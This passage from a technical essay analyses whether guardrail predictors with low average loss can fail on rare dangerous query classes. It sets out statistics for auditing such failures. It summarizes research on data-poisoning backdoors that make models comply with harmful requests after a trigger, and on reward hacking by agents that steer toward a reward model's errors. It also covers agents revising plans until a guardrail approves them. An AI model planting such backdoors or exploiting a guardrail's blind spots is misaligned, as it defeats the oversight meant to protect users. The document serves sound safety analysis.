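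The usual measure of multicalibration error also weights each group by its mass, so a group of mass p can contribute no more than p to the error. A guarantee that the error is at most e therefore does not constrain groups of mass e or less. In the example, the 89-percentage-point gap contributes only about 2.3 × 10⁻⁴.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the number of examples needed to reach error e grows as 1/e³ when the number of groups may increase as e shrinks, compared with 1/e² for ordinary calibration. At the cubic rate, getting the error below 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ would take on the order of 80 billion examples. With a small, fixed set of groups, the rate is 1/e² and the figure drops to about 20 million. Both figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors. The paper also notes that the original 2018 multicalibration algorithm assumed a minimum group mass.

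These counts assume that examples arrive at random. If developers can write or generate examples from a rare class, they can get enough of them far more easily, but they again have to choose which classes to cover.

### Harms that need many coordinated errors

A trained predictor will make errors, and the main safety argument in the 2026 paper concerns how likely they are to form a pattern that produces a particular harm. The argument isn't meant to protect every class. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which summarizes it, explains that serious harm would require coordinated, sustained departures from honest prediction across many separate answers.

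Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a set limit, compared with never releasing an answer. (The log-odds of a probability x are ln(x/(1 − x)), and the target posterior supplies the probabilities here.) They then group predictors into *loss bands*, each of which contains predictors with nearly the same training loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks are randomly initialized and untrained. C_bad is a cap on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band. Their theorem says that, at every step of training,

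probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The bound holds in each band because the dangerous fraction is at most R_shell before training, and therefore at most C_bad × R_shell afterward. The average over the bands is then also at most C_bad × R_shell.

If R_shell is 10⁻¹² and C_bad is 1,000, at most one training run in a billion produces a dangerous predictor. If R_shell is 10⁻³ with the same C_bad, the bound is vacuous. The theorem's usefulness therefore depends on how small the two quantities are, and according to the paper, neither can be computed directly in practice.

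The paper illustrates why R_shell might be tiny with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm is severe damage to the mental health of many users who were well at the start. To cause it, the chatbot would have to influence each user gradually, with the guardrail wrongly approving many of its messages. Suppose this takes 100 wrong approvals for each of 100 users, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the predictors in a loss band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is (10⁻²)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues caution that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. R_shell is the actual fraction of predictors with the whole pattern of errors.

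The training loss contributes almost nothing to this result. Suppose the objective covers a billion equally weighted queries, and the predictor answers 0.01 on the 10,000 critical ones where the target posterior is 0.9. These errors add

10⁴ × 3.82/10⁹ ≈ 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ nats

to the average, or about 4% of an excess loss of 0.001. That excess loss leaves room for about 260,000 such errors, 26 times as many as the harm requires. LawZero states that the objective directly penalizes the miscalibration that serious harm would demand. It does, but in this example the penalty is far too small to rule the pattern out.

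A coverage floor could make the loss more informative. If there were only 100,000 safety queries and they had 1% of the weight, 10,000 errors would affect a tenth of them and add 0.0038 nats. An excess loss of 0.001 would then rule out that many errors. But according to the paper, the number of possible queries is probably astronomically large, in which case 10,000 errors would probably be a tiny share of the safety queries too.

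What could make the pattern unlikely is its sparsity, meaning that very few of the possible ways to reach a given loss include it. An appendix to the paper works this out geometrically. It treats a predictor's errors as a point in a space with one dimension per query, so that in the simplest case the predictors in a loss band lie on a sphere. Suppose every point on the sphere is equally likely and m of the d dimensions matter for the harm. On average, those m dimensions account for a share m/d of the total squared error. The chance that they account for a share v or more is at most

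exp[−(d/2) × D],

where D is the two-outcome Kullback–Leibler divergence from v to m/d.

In the chatbot example, m/d is 10⁻⁵. If we treat log loss as squared error, the harmful pattern needs a share of about 0.038, which is 3,800 times the average. D is then about 0.28, and the bound is roughly 10 to the power of −60 million.

That calculation gives every query the same weight. When a query has less weight, its answer can be further from P for the same increase in average loss. In the geometric model, each query adds ε/d to the average loss, whatever its weight. With ε = 0.001, a query with 1/3,820 of the average weight would typically have a loss of 3.82 nats, though squared error is a crude approximation for errors this large. Bad answers on very rare queries would therefore be normal, even without coordination. But they would overstate the risk about as often as they understated it. If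 the directions were independent, the chance that 10,000 errors all understated the risk would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰.

### When one feature controls many answers

Independence is hard to defend for a neural network, which uses the same parameters to compute all its answers. Suppose the network relies on one internal feature to recognize dangerous messages, and the feature fails for a particular style of conversation. All 10,000 answers can then be wrong together. If one predictor in a million has this fault, the fraction of predictors that make all the errors is at least 10⁻⁶, however many errors the harm requires. An attacker who poisons the training data can plant a backdoor that works this way, though the paper assumes that nobody has manipulated the data.

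Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Their sparsity estimate weakens if the harmful errors align with "flat, high-volume directions" of the loss, which are changes to the predictor that barely affect its loss and that many predictors share. They say the harmful errors need to show up in the loss, or at least not align with such directions.

Errors on a rare class can fail this condition. Failing to learn to recognize dangerous plans adds only about 0.001 nats to the predictor's loss. That predictor may also be simpler than one that has learned the exception, and if random initialization favors simple predictors, it could take up more of its loss band.

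The paper gives some reasons to expect the opposite. Training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, so nothing directly pushes it toward a particular harm. And if a network's initial harm estimates are near 50%, they have to fall a long way before it rates dangerous plans as safe. These points make a pattern of errors that looks deliberate less likely, but they are weaker reasons to rule out a blind spot. Most plans are harmless, so training has to lower the harm estimates for most queries. It may also lower them for rare dangerous plans until the network learns to distinguish those from harmless ones.

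The paper suggests searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors and testing whether features available to the training process, such as gradients, predict which ones are dangerous. Finding many dangerous predictors in a band would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would be much weaker evidence for it, because no feasible number of training runs could confirm a fraction like 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

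The argument also offers little protection when one error is enough to cause harm. Under the chatbot example's assumptions, the fraction is 10⁻²⁰ for a harm that needs ten errors but 1% for a harm that needs one. The toxin query may need only one, because a single released answer could give someone the confirmation they need. LawZero acknowledges that the argument doesn't by itself cover "one-off honest mistakes," and on many high-stakes queries one such mistake can be enough to cause harm.

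### Generalizing from common queries to rare ones

Training may never include some rare classes at all. Their only protection is that a network may apply what it learned from common queries. If a class has mass p and training uses n independent examples, the chance that none comes from the class is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵖⁿ.

A class with a mass of one in a million has a 37% chance of being absent from a million examples and about a 0.005% chance of being absent from ten million. For a class with a mass of one in a billion, the chance is still 99% after ten million.

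Classes that never appear in training can together make up a noticeable share of future queries. Suppose 10% of all queries belong to a hundred million classes, each with a probability of one in a billion. After a billion training examples, about 37 million of these classes have never appeared, and together they account for about 3.7% of future queries.

Developers could estimate that 3.7% without knowing how common each class is. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of classes that appear exactly once in the examples by n. Its expected value is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ over all classes, which is almost the same as the expected share of future queries that come from unseen classes, the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ. The estimate requires only some way of sorting the examples into classes.

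Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) models data with such a long tail. The data come from many subpopulations, and the rare ones together make up a substantial share. A learner may see only one example from a subpopulation and be unable to tell whether it is an outlier or the first of many. Feldman showed that, in this setting, a learner has to memorize the labels of such examples to get close to the lowest achievable error. Memorization can help with a class that has appeared once, but for a class that has never appeared, the predictor has to rely on what it learned from other data.

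If nothing connects an unseen class to the rest of the data, an algorithm has no basis for predicting it. *Finite-Query Coherent Projection of Black-Box Conditional Predictions* (2026) proves this for a simple case. In each of N contexts, the correct probability is either ½ + γ or ½ − γ, chosen at random and independently of the others. An algorithm can look up the exact probability in B of these contexts and must then make predictions for all N. Its best prediction in any context it hasn't looked up is ½. Its average loss is therefore at least (1 − B/N) times the loss from answering ½, which is at least 2γ².

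If the two possible probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, answering ½ adds 0.37 nats of loss. With a trillion contexts and a billion lookups, the average added loss is still about 0.37 nats, hundreds of times the excess loss used in these examples. Requiring the algorithm's predictions to be consistent with one another doesn't reduce this average.

If the predictor answered ½, a guardrail would block the plan, which would at least be safe. But a predictor that has learned from common queries that plans are usually harmless might generalize and answer 0.01, causing the guardrail to let a harmful plan through.

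Real queries have much more structure than this. Bengio and colleagues require every future event in their model to share a causal mechanism with some past event, much as the same laws of physics apply at all times. They also expect a network to understand new statements because language builds meanings from familiar parts. LawZero adds that a predictor can't be both accurate and reasonably efficient by memorizing facts, so it has to learn general principles such as Newton's laws.

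These are good reasons to think that generalization is possible. The target posterior would make full use of any shared mechanism that the data supported, but a trained network might not. It could correctly predict the effects of common chemicals and still fail to apply the same chemistry to an unusual description of a toxin. The paper treats its assumptions about language as premises to test, for example by checking whether the predictor answers paraphrases and translations consistently.

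We can say how much generalization would be enough. Suppose the average loss on a rare class is at most c times the average loss on a related common class of mass m. The common class has an average loss of at most ε/m, so the error rate in the rare class satisfies

r ≤ cε/(mt).

With ε = 0.001, t = 3.82, m = 0.1 and c = 10, at most 2.6% of answers in the rare class can be bad. The bound no longer depends on the class mass p, so it would hold for a class of any size.

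Finding c is difficult. For the predictor that answers 1% to everything, the average loss is about 3.8 nats on the dangerous class and a few millionths of a nat on ordinary plans, so c is more than a million. A predictor that had learned to recognize danger could have the same ε and a c close to 1. Someone has to check answers from the rare class to tell the two predictors apart.

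## Experiments on models that fail only on rare inputs

The class bound allows a predictor with a small average loss to fail on a whole rare class, but it doesn't show whether trained networks do. Some researchers have planted a failure in the training data and checked whether the model still behaved normally on other inputs. This shows that a network can learn such a failure, but we need experiments without planted failures to find out whether ordinary training produces them.

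### A failure planted with 250 documents

In a data poisoning attack, someone adds documents to a model's training data to change its behavior. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100.

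The larger models trained on far more clean text, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model, compared with 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model, yet the outcome was much the same. After the trigger, the models' output rose in perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) by more than 200, and a rise of 50 is already noticeable. Without the trigger, the models wrote coherent text. In separate fine-tuning experiments, poisoned models complied with harmful requests that contained the trigger and otherwise behaved normally, even when a prompt contained a similar phrase.

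This failure would barely change the average loss over all queries. If the trigger were as common in use as the poisoned text was in the largest model's training data, and each triggered answer had 12 nats more loss than a cleanly trained predictor's, the average would rise by about 0.00002 nats.

The gibberish is hardly an error relative to the target posterior, though, because an ideal reasoner who had read the same poisoned documents would also expect gibberish after the trigger. The experiment therefore shows that a network can keep a separate behavior for a tiny class of inputs without disturbing the rest, but it isn't evidence that an honestly trained predictor will deviate from P. It also gives some reason for optimism about rare classes, since a 13-billion-parameter model learned a rule from 250 examples scattered through 260 billion tokens.

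Souly and colleagues did not test whether the planted behavior survives the safety training that usually follows. In one setting, more training on clean data slowly weakened the behavior.

### Rare facts in ordinary training

In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained small language models without planting a failure. They used invented biographies, each giving six facts about a person, such as a birth city and an employer. They divided the people evenly into nine groups and showed the models the first group's biographies once, the second group's twice, the third group's four times, and so on up to 256 times for the ninth. They then compared standard 16-bit arithmetic with simulated 4-bit arithmetic, which takes less compute but rounds numbers more coarsely.

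In the main comparison, the final losses on new biographies of the same people differed by only 0.5%. Lu and Zhang also compared losses on the tokens that state the facts, grouped by how often each fact was seen. The 4-bit models' loss on these tokens was 0.67 to 0.85 nats higher for facts seen one to four times, but at most 0.07 nats higher for facts seen 32 times or more.

The average hides this because the rare facts have so little weight. Of every 511 training biographies, 7 (1.4%) came from the three rarest groups and 256 came from the most common. The gap on fact tokens was 0.04 nats when weighted by frequency and 0.32 nats when every fact had equal weight. Lu and Zhang prove that the average hides the damage in this way whenever coarse arithmetic delays the learning of every fact by the same factor and the models have already learned the common facts.

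The 4-bit models were 11 to 12 percentage points less likely to recall facts seen two to four times. Overall, they needed about 1.32 times as many exposures to reach the same recall. An adapted version of a published recipe for 4-bit training closed 60% of the gap in loss but only 42% of the gap in exposures (on a logarithmic scale), so a developer who watched only the loss would overestimate how much the recipe improved recall.

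This evidence bears directly on an honestly trained predictor because the models minimized log loss on unmanipulated data. Every fact was in that data, so an ideal reasoner would generally have known it after one reading, and the models' errors on these facts are therefore mostly excess loss. But Lu and Zhang compared two trained models with each other, not with a target posterior, and the largest had fewer than 100 million parameters. The models also had only a higher error rate on the rare facts, whereas the bound permits total failure on them.

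### Classes that a model never learns

Total failure does occur when a model is too small for its data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 70 million parameters on a mix of ordinary web text and 320,000 invented biographies. When biographies made up 20% of the training tokens, recall stayed near zero, even after training on each biography about 3,000 times. Recall began to improve steadily only when the share passed 30%. In a larger model trained on four times as many biographies, recall rose from near zero at a 30% share to about 80% at a 40% share.

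The biographies make up 20% of the training data, so they are not a rare class, and failing on all of them noticeably raises the average loss. But each biography accounted for only about 6 × 10⁻⁷ of the tokens. Gu and colleagues explain the result as a knapsack problem. A network has limited capacity, and training puts each bit of it where it lowers the average loss most. If a bit used for web text always lowers the loss more than a bit used for a biography, the network learns no biographies at all.

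The theory predicts a threshold frequency, below which a model of size M doesn't learn a fact:

f ∝ 1/M^(α + 1),

where α is the exponent with which the loss on web text falls as models grow. Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283, which gives an exponent of 1.283. The thresholds they measured gave 1.152. At that rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

In one experiment, discarding half of the biographies while keeping the total share of biography text in the mixture low raised recall from near zero to 37%, because each remaining biography appeared more often. Conversely, if a guardrail gives safety queries a fixed share of training, adding more kinds of danger makes each kind rarer and could push all of them below the threshold.

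Facts like these have to be memorized one by one, whereas much of what a guardrail needs is a general ability to judge plans. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied skills by inserting two artificial tasks into the training data of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were comparing two symbols in a hidden order and modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). They held out half of each task's 10,000 examples for testing, so a model could pass only by learning the rule. The frequency ranged from about a thousand examples per training batch to one example every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks.

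Huang and colleagues derive this pattern in a simplified linear model. Each task consists of features, and a feature's value to the model is

u = (frequency of the task) × (importance of the feature within the task).

A model with room for N features keeps the N most valuable. Suppose almost all the data come from one common task, whose j-th feature has a value of 1/j², and a second task makes up one example in a thousand. The second task's main feature then has a value of 0.001, so the model keeps it only after 31 features of the common task. If the second task makes up one example in 100,000, 316 features of the common task come first. In this setup, more data from the same mixture doesn't help.

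The researchers also observed that small models learned some of a rare task each time it appeared, but updates from other text then overwrote what they had learned. Larger models retained more between appearances. Presenting the same number of examples in larger groups with longer gaps made learning worse, so the outcome depends on more than the task's overall share of the training text.

A model learned almost nothing from 3,000 readings of each biography, even though 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger. The trigger is one simple rule, whereas the 320,000 biographies contain 1.6 million unrelated facts. The mass of a class alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a network will learn it. A dangerous class might be easier to learn if it follows a simple rule than if it requires many separate facts.

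In both experiments, models failed to learn whole classes even though nobody had planted a failure in training. But neither experiment measured the distance from a target posterior, and the largest models were far smaller than today's. In both, larger models learned what smaller ones had missed.

### Factual accuracy in large models

Large models trained on real text are also less accurate on rarer facts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared how often facts appeared in the training data of OLMo, an open language model, with how often the model recalled them. After about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of frequency was 0.93.

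Outsiders can't count facts in most models' training data, so Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, used the number of scholarly works on a topic as a substitute. They asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. Across 16 models of known size, an S-shaped curve based on model size and topic frequency explained 60% of the variation in scores. According to that curve, a model needs about twice as many parameters to score equally well on a topic ten times rarer.

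DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest average score, 0.85. It scored 0.90 on climate change, the subject of about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, the subject of 32. Each topic's score is based on only about ten references. Across all 24 topics, the model's scores were almost uncorrelated with topic frequency, so the low score may have more to do with that topic than with rarity.

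Other recent models show a clearer gap between popular and rare subjects. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), GPT-5's factuality scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 on popular subjects and from 0.50 to 0.63 on rare ones. The Llama and Qwen models in the same test scored about twice as high on popular subjects as on rare ones.

However, a model can have low accuracy without having excess loss. If a fact never appears in the training data, the target posterior is uncertain about it too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses a version of the Good–Turing estimate to give a lower bound on errors about arbitrary facts. A predictor that spreads its probability over many possible birthdays may get a person's birthday wrong and still match P exactly. Some of GPT-5's errors on rare subjects may be of this kind, and factuality scores can't distinguish them from errors an ideal reasoner would have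 avoided.

Experiments that supply the facts during training avoid some of this difficulty. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), models continued training on documents that contained updated facts. In one long run, perplexity fell steadily and then leveled off, while recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes through the documents and then collapsed. Models gained little on rarely mentioned subjects, and no model ever learned the facts about some of these subjects, even though the documents contained those facts.

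### When optimization finds the rare cases

A query class that is rare in training can become common later if something steers toward it. An AI agent chooses its own actions, so it can spend all its time in situations that were rare in training. This matters for *reward models*, which are trained to score an agent's behavior and then used to train the agent.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved that a reward model with low average error can still produce an agent with high *regret*, meaning that the agent earns much less true reward than it could have. For any fixed average error above zero, there are training distributions for which some reward model has an error that small and still leads to high regret. This can happen when bad behavior leads to situations that the training data barely cover. Low regret is guaranteed if the error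 is small enough for the particular training distribution.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and a reward model is correct except in one of every 10,000 situations, where it gives 1 instead of 0. Its average error is 0.0001. An agent that maximizes the learned reward can go to those situations every time and earn no true reward. If the best possible agent earns 0.9, the regret is 0.9.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the reward model's error on the situations an agent visits. The bound depends on the model's squared error in training and on an amplification factor, which grows as the agent moves toward situations that were rare in training. If the agent visits only a class of mass p, in the same proportions as in training, the model's average squared error there can be 1/p times the training average, as in the class bound. In the example,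 the training average is 0.0001 and 1/p is 10,000, so the average squared error can reach 1, which covers the whole range of rewards.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested a closely related failure in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In one of their simulated mazes, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner. A mouse that learns to go to the corner usually earns the reward, but fails when the cheese is somewhere else.

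They first prove that such a failure is possible. Let α be the share of training mazes in which the two goals conflict, and let the total reward in each maze lie between 0 and 1. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses no reward in mazes where the goals agree and at most 1 where they conflict, so its average shortfall is at most α. If training can stop at any behavior whose average reward is within ε of the best, it can produce this mouse when α ≤ ε. This condition is the bound p ≤ ε/t with p = α and t = 1.

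The researchers varied α from 0.001% to 10% and tested the trained agents only on mazes where the goals conflict. With standard training, agents in two of the three environments pursued the wrong goal until α reached about 10%. In the third, an α of 1% was enough to prevent this. The agents still did well in ordinary mazes, so at α = 1% the wrong goal could lower the average reward by at most 0.01.

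The researchers designed mazes that encouraged the wrong goal, but they did not plant it directly, as a poisoner plants a trigger. The mouse navigated well, but to the wrong place. Training methods that replay the mazes where the agent falls furthest short did better, and in the corner environment all of them worked at 1%. But the agents were small, and they learned from rewards for their actions. The Scientist AI design avoids such rewards, so the result is weak evidence about whether an honest predictor would acquire a goal.

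The theorem about reward models is more relevant to a guardrail, because the agent being checked chooses the predictor's queries. If the agent keeps revising a plan until the guardrail approves it, the search will favor dangerous plans whose danger the predictor underestimates, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

### Training on the failures

An obvious response is to search for the failures and train on them. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the research group Redwood Research made an early attempt in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). One language model continued short stories, and a classifier filtered out any continuation in which a character was injured, with injury standing in for catastrophe. The researchers paid people to write passages containing injuries that the classifier would wrongly accept, added these to the training data, and repeated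 the process with better tools.

They then tested the classifiers on 100,033 ordinary passages, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original classifier missed two of these, or 0.08%, and the three adversarially trained versions each missed two or three. All four rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages.

Without tools, people searching for failures took 20 minutes on average to find an injury that the original classifier missed, and 44 minutes for the final version. With tools, they took 13 and 26 minutes. Adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure but didn't eliminate failures, and the ordinary test didn't detect the improvement. Nobody planted these failures in the classifier, which was trained on honest labels, and they are similar to the failures that matter for a guardrail. But the classifier was small even for 2022, and many of the later examples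 were borderline.

In an interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" compared with the team's original hopes. The gains applied to the kinds of attack used in training, and he expected other attacks would still work.

Later work on the board game Go supports that expectation. KataGo, a very strong Go program, had a weakness, which nobody had planted, involving groups of stones that form a ring. The developer added examples of the attack to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65% of its games. After another round of training on new examples, another attacker won 56%, even when KataGo searched far more deeply before each move. Humans can easily play these positions correctly. The win rates come from opponents trained to reach the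 weak positions, so they don't measure how often KataGo makes the same mistake in ordinary games.

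## How many spot-checks a rare class needs

Measuring how often a predictor fails in ordinary use requires grading a sample of its answers. For a rare class, the number of spot-checks needed depends mostly on where the sample comes from. A few hundred answers from the class itself can be enough to show that its error rate is below 1%, but it can take millions if the sample is drawn from all traffic.

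### The rule of three

Suppose an auditor grades n answers, chosen independently and at random from a class, and finds no bad ones. If the class error rate is r, each answer is good with probability 1 − r, so the chance of a clean sample is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

The auditor wants this chance to be at most δ. Setting it equal to δ and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(δ)/ln(1 − r).

With δ = 0.05, it takes 299 clean checks to rule out an error rate of 1% and 2,995 to rule out 0.1%. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, so

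n ≈ 3/r.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The rule also works in reverse, so n clean checks put an upper bound of about 3/n on the error rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some surgeons were claiming zero mortality for new operations. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can claim only that the death rate is probably below 3%.

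The 95% describes the audit procedure, which would find no errors at most one time in twenty if the error rate were 1% or higher. The auditor's confidence in this predictor should also depend on what the auditor believed beforehand. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how far a clean result should shift the odds between two possible error rates, one half the other. By this formula, 299 clean checks multiply the odds in favor of 0.5% over 1% by about 4.5. A tenfold shift takes 458 clean checks, or 4,602 if the two rates are 0.05% and 0.1%.

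For high-stakes queries, an error rate of 1% may be far too high. In the service with ten million queries a day, a class with a mass of 10⁻⁴ receives 1,000 queries a day, so a 1% error rate means ten bad answers daily. To show that the class gets fewer than one bad answer a year, the auditor has to bring the bound on its error rate below 1 in 365,000. That takes about 1.1 million clean checks, which is every query in the class for three years. For any class, showing fewer than one bad answer in a given period takes about three times that period, even if the auditor checks every query. Developers would probably replace the model long before the audit finished, and the auditor would have to start again.

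### Allowing for some failures

An audit that tolerates no bad answers also rejects many predictors that meet the standard. If the true error rate is 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, a sample of 299 has no bad answers only 22% of the time. The auditor can reject fewer of these predictors by grading more answers and accepting a few bad ones.

| Bad answers found | 95% upper bound on r | Checks needed to show r is below 1% | Chance of passing if r is 0.5% | Chance of passing if r is 0.1% |
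|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 300 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 474 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 630 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 775 | 46% | 99% |

These constants come from a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. After finding k bad answers among n, the auditor looks for the error rate at which a result this good or better would have a chance of exactly δ. That rate is the solution of

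Σ C(n, i) rⁱ (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summing over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i answers from n. With k = 0, the sum is just (1 − r)ⁿ, as before. For small r, only the expected number of bad answers matters, μ = nr, and the equation becomes

e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2 + … + μᵏ/k!) = δ.

With one bad answer, e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = 0.05 gives μ = 4.74, so the bound on r is 4.74/n. A teaching table, *Confidence limits for the expectation*, lists the values of μ for up to 30 failures. *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters* (Scholz, 2007) shows that the exact bound is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which any spreadsheet can compute. In one of Scholz's examples, 12 failures in 1,600 trials, an observed rate of 0.75%, give an upper bound of 1.21%.

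The method is "exact" because the bound falls below the true rate with a chance of at most δ, whatever the true rate is. Failures come in whole numbers, so the chance is often smaller than δ and the bound is somewhat conservative. Some statisticians prefer intervals that contain the true rate 95% of the time on average across possible rates. Scholz favors the conservative version for accidents and defects. The textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is useless here because it runs from zero to zero when the sample has no failures.

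An auditor who only needs to know whether the error rate is too high should also use a one-sided bound. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of missing the true rate at each end, which raises the constant for a sample with no errors from 3.00 to 3.69 and the number of checks needed by 23%.

### Sampling from all traffic or from the class

So far the auditor has drawn every query from the class. If the auditor draws from all traffic instead, a query belongs to the class with probability p, and by the rule of three it takes about 3/p draws to have a 95% chance of meeting even one member. A draw turns up a bad answer in the class with probability p × r, so bounding the class error rate takes about

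n ≈ 3/(pr)

draws with no bad answer in the class. With p = 10⁻⁴ and r = 1%, that is three million random checks, compared with 299 from the class. The three million contain about 300 members of the class, and the rest contribute nothing to the bound.

| Class mass, p | Random draws to meet one member | Random draws to show r is below 1% | Draws from the class to show the same |
|---|---|---|---|
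| 1 in 100 | 300 | 30,000 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 million | 299 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 300 million | 299 |

A clean random sample therefore has the same weakness as a small average loss. If n random checks find no bad answers, the overall share of bad answers is probably below 3/n, but a class that makes up less than 3/n of queries could still get only bad answers. 1,500 clean checks leave classes of up to 0.2% of queries unprotected, as does an excess loss of 0.001 nats with a threshold of 0.5 nats. Kaur examined eight widely used test suites, the largest with 2,100 items. If a model passed all 2,100, the bound on its error rate would be 0.14%, or one in 701.

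Researchers can mistake a sample with no rare cases for evidence about those cases. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment on how AI models respond when their tools occasionally fail. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 95% of runs with 50 trials contain no failure. In the first version of the experiment, none of the 90 runs at the three lowest rates contained a failure, so those runs gave no information about how the models would respond to one.

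The remedy is *stratified sampling*, in which the auditor divides the queries into classes and grades a chosen number from each, however rare the class is. The auditor can still estimate the overall error rate by multiplying each class's share of queries, p, by its error rate, r, and adding the results.

Stratified sampling still can't draw more queries from a class than the service receives. In the service described earlier, a class with a mass of 10⁻⁴ receives 299 queries in about seven hours. A class with a mass of 10⁻⁷ receives one a day, so the auditor has to wait ten months for 299 or write test queries. Importance sampling and extrapolation can sometimes further reduce the number of spot-checks needed, but they require extra assumptions.

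### Measuring an error rate

It is much cheaper to show that an error rate is below 1% than to find out what it is. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, argue that the margin of error should be a fraction of the rate itself, since a margin of one percentage point is useless for a rate of 0.1%. If g is that fraction, the usual approximation at 95% confidence is

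n = 1.96² × (1 − r)/(g²r).

To estimate a 1% rate to within 20% of its value (0.8% to 1.2%), the auditor needs about 9,500 members of the class, 32 times the 299 needed to bound the rate. A rate of 0.1% takes about 96,000. In both cases the sample should contain about 95 bad answers, because the relative precision depends almost entirely on how many bad answers it contains. Finding 9,500 members of a class with a mass of 10⁻⁴ by drawing from all traffic would take about 95 million draws.

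The formula also requires a guess at r before the audit begins. If the true rate is a tenth of the guess, the sample will contain about 10 failures instead of 95, and the margin will be roughly 60% of the rate.

Kaur calculates that a developer must test the old and new versions on about 3,700 queries each to have an 80% chance of detecting that a repair has halved a 1% error rate. With 520 queries, the size of the popular test suite AdvBench, the chance is 23%.

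### Auditing a finite log

Sometimes an audit covers a fixed set of answers, such as those a guardrail gave last month. The auditor then never needs to grade the same answer twice, and each good answer removed from the pool makes the remaining bad ones more likely to be drawn next.

Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, worked out a simple formula for this case while studying election recounts. Suppose a log contains N answers and the auditor wants a 95% chance of finding at least one bad answer if there are b or more. The rule of three suggests 3N/b draws. If the auditor drew with replacement, some of those draws would repeat, and the expected number of distinct answers would be about N(1 − e^(−3/b)). Rivest's proposal is to grade that many distinct answers:

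n ≈ N(1 − e^(−3/b)).

With 400 answers and b = 10, the rule of three gives 120 checks, this formula gives 104, and the exact minimum is 103. Rivest had no proof that the formula always works, but for every log of up to 5,000 answers, its result was within four checks of the exact minimum and almost never too low.

The correction greatly reduces the number of answers to grade only when the sample makes up much of the log. To detect a 1% error rate, the auditor must grade 95 answers from a log of 100, 258 from a log of 1,000, or 294 from a log of 10,000. An auditor who ignores the correction and uses 3/r grades more answers than necessary but is never overconfident. Rivest also warns against rules such as "check 1% of everything", which give 95% confidence only if the log contains at least 300 bad answers.

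For high-stakes queries, b may have to be 1. The chance of finding a single bad answer is n/N, so 95% confidence requires grading 95% of the log. For the class that receives one query a day, the auditor would have to grade 193 of a year's 365 answers to detect four bad ones, but 347 to detect one, so it makes sense to grade all of them. The result would cover only that year's answers. A claim about future queries needs the larger samples from the rule of three.

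### Several classes and repeated looks

A developer may want to audit many dangerous classes together. Suppose there are 100 of them, each with an error rate of exactly 1%, and the auditor grades 299 answers from each. Each class has about a 5% chance of showing no errors, so about five will pass by luck.

To keep the chance of any such mistake below δ, the auditor can divide δ by the number of classes, M. Each class then needs

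n ≈ ln(M/δ)/r

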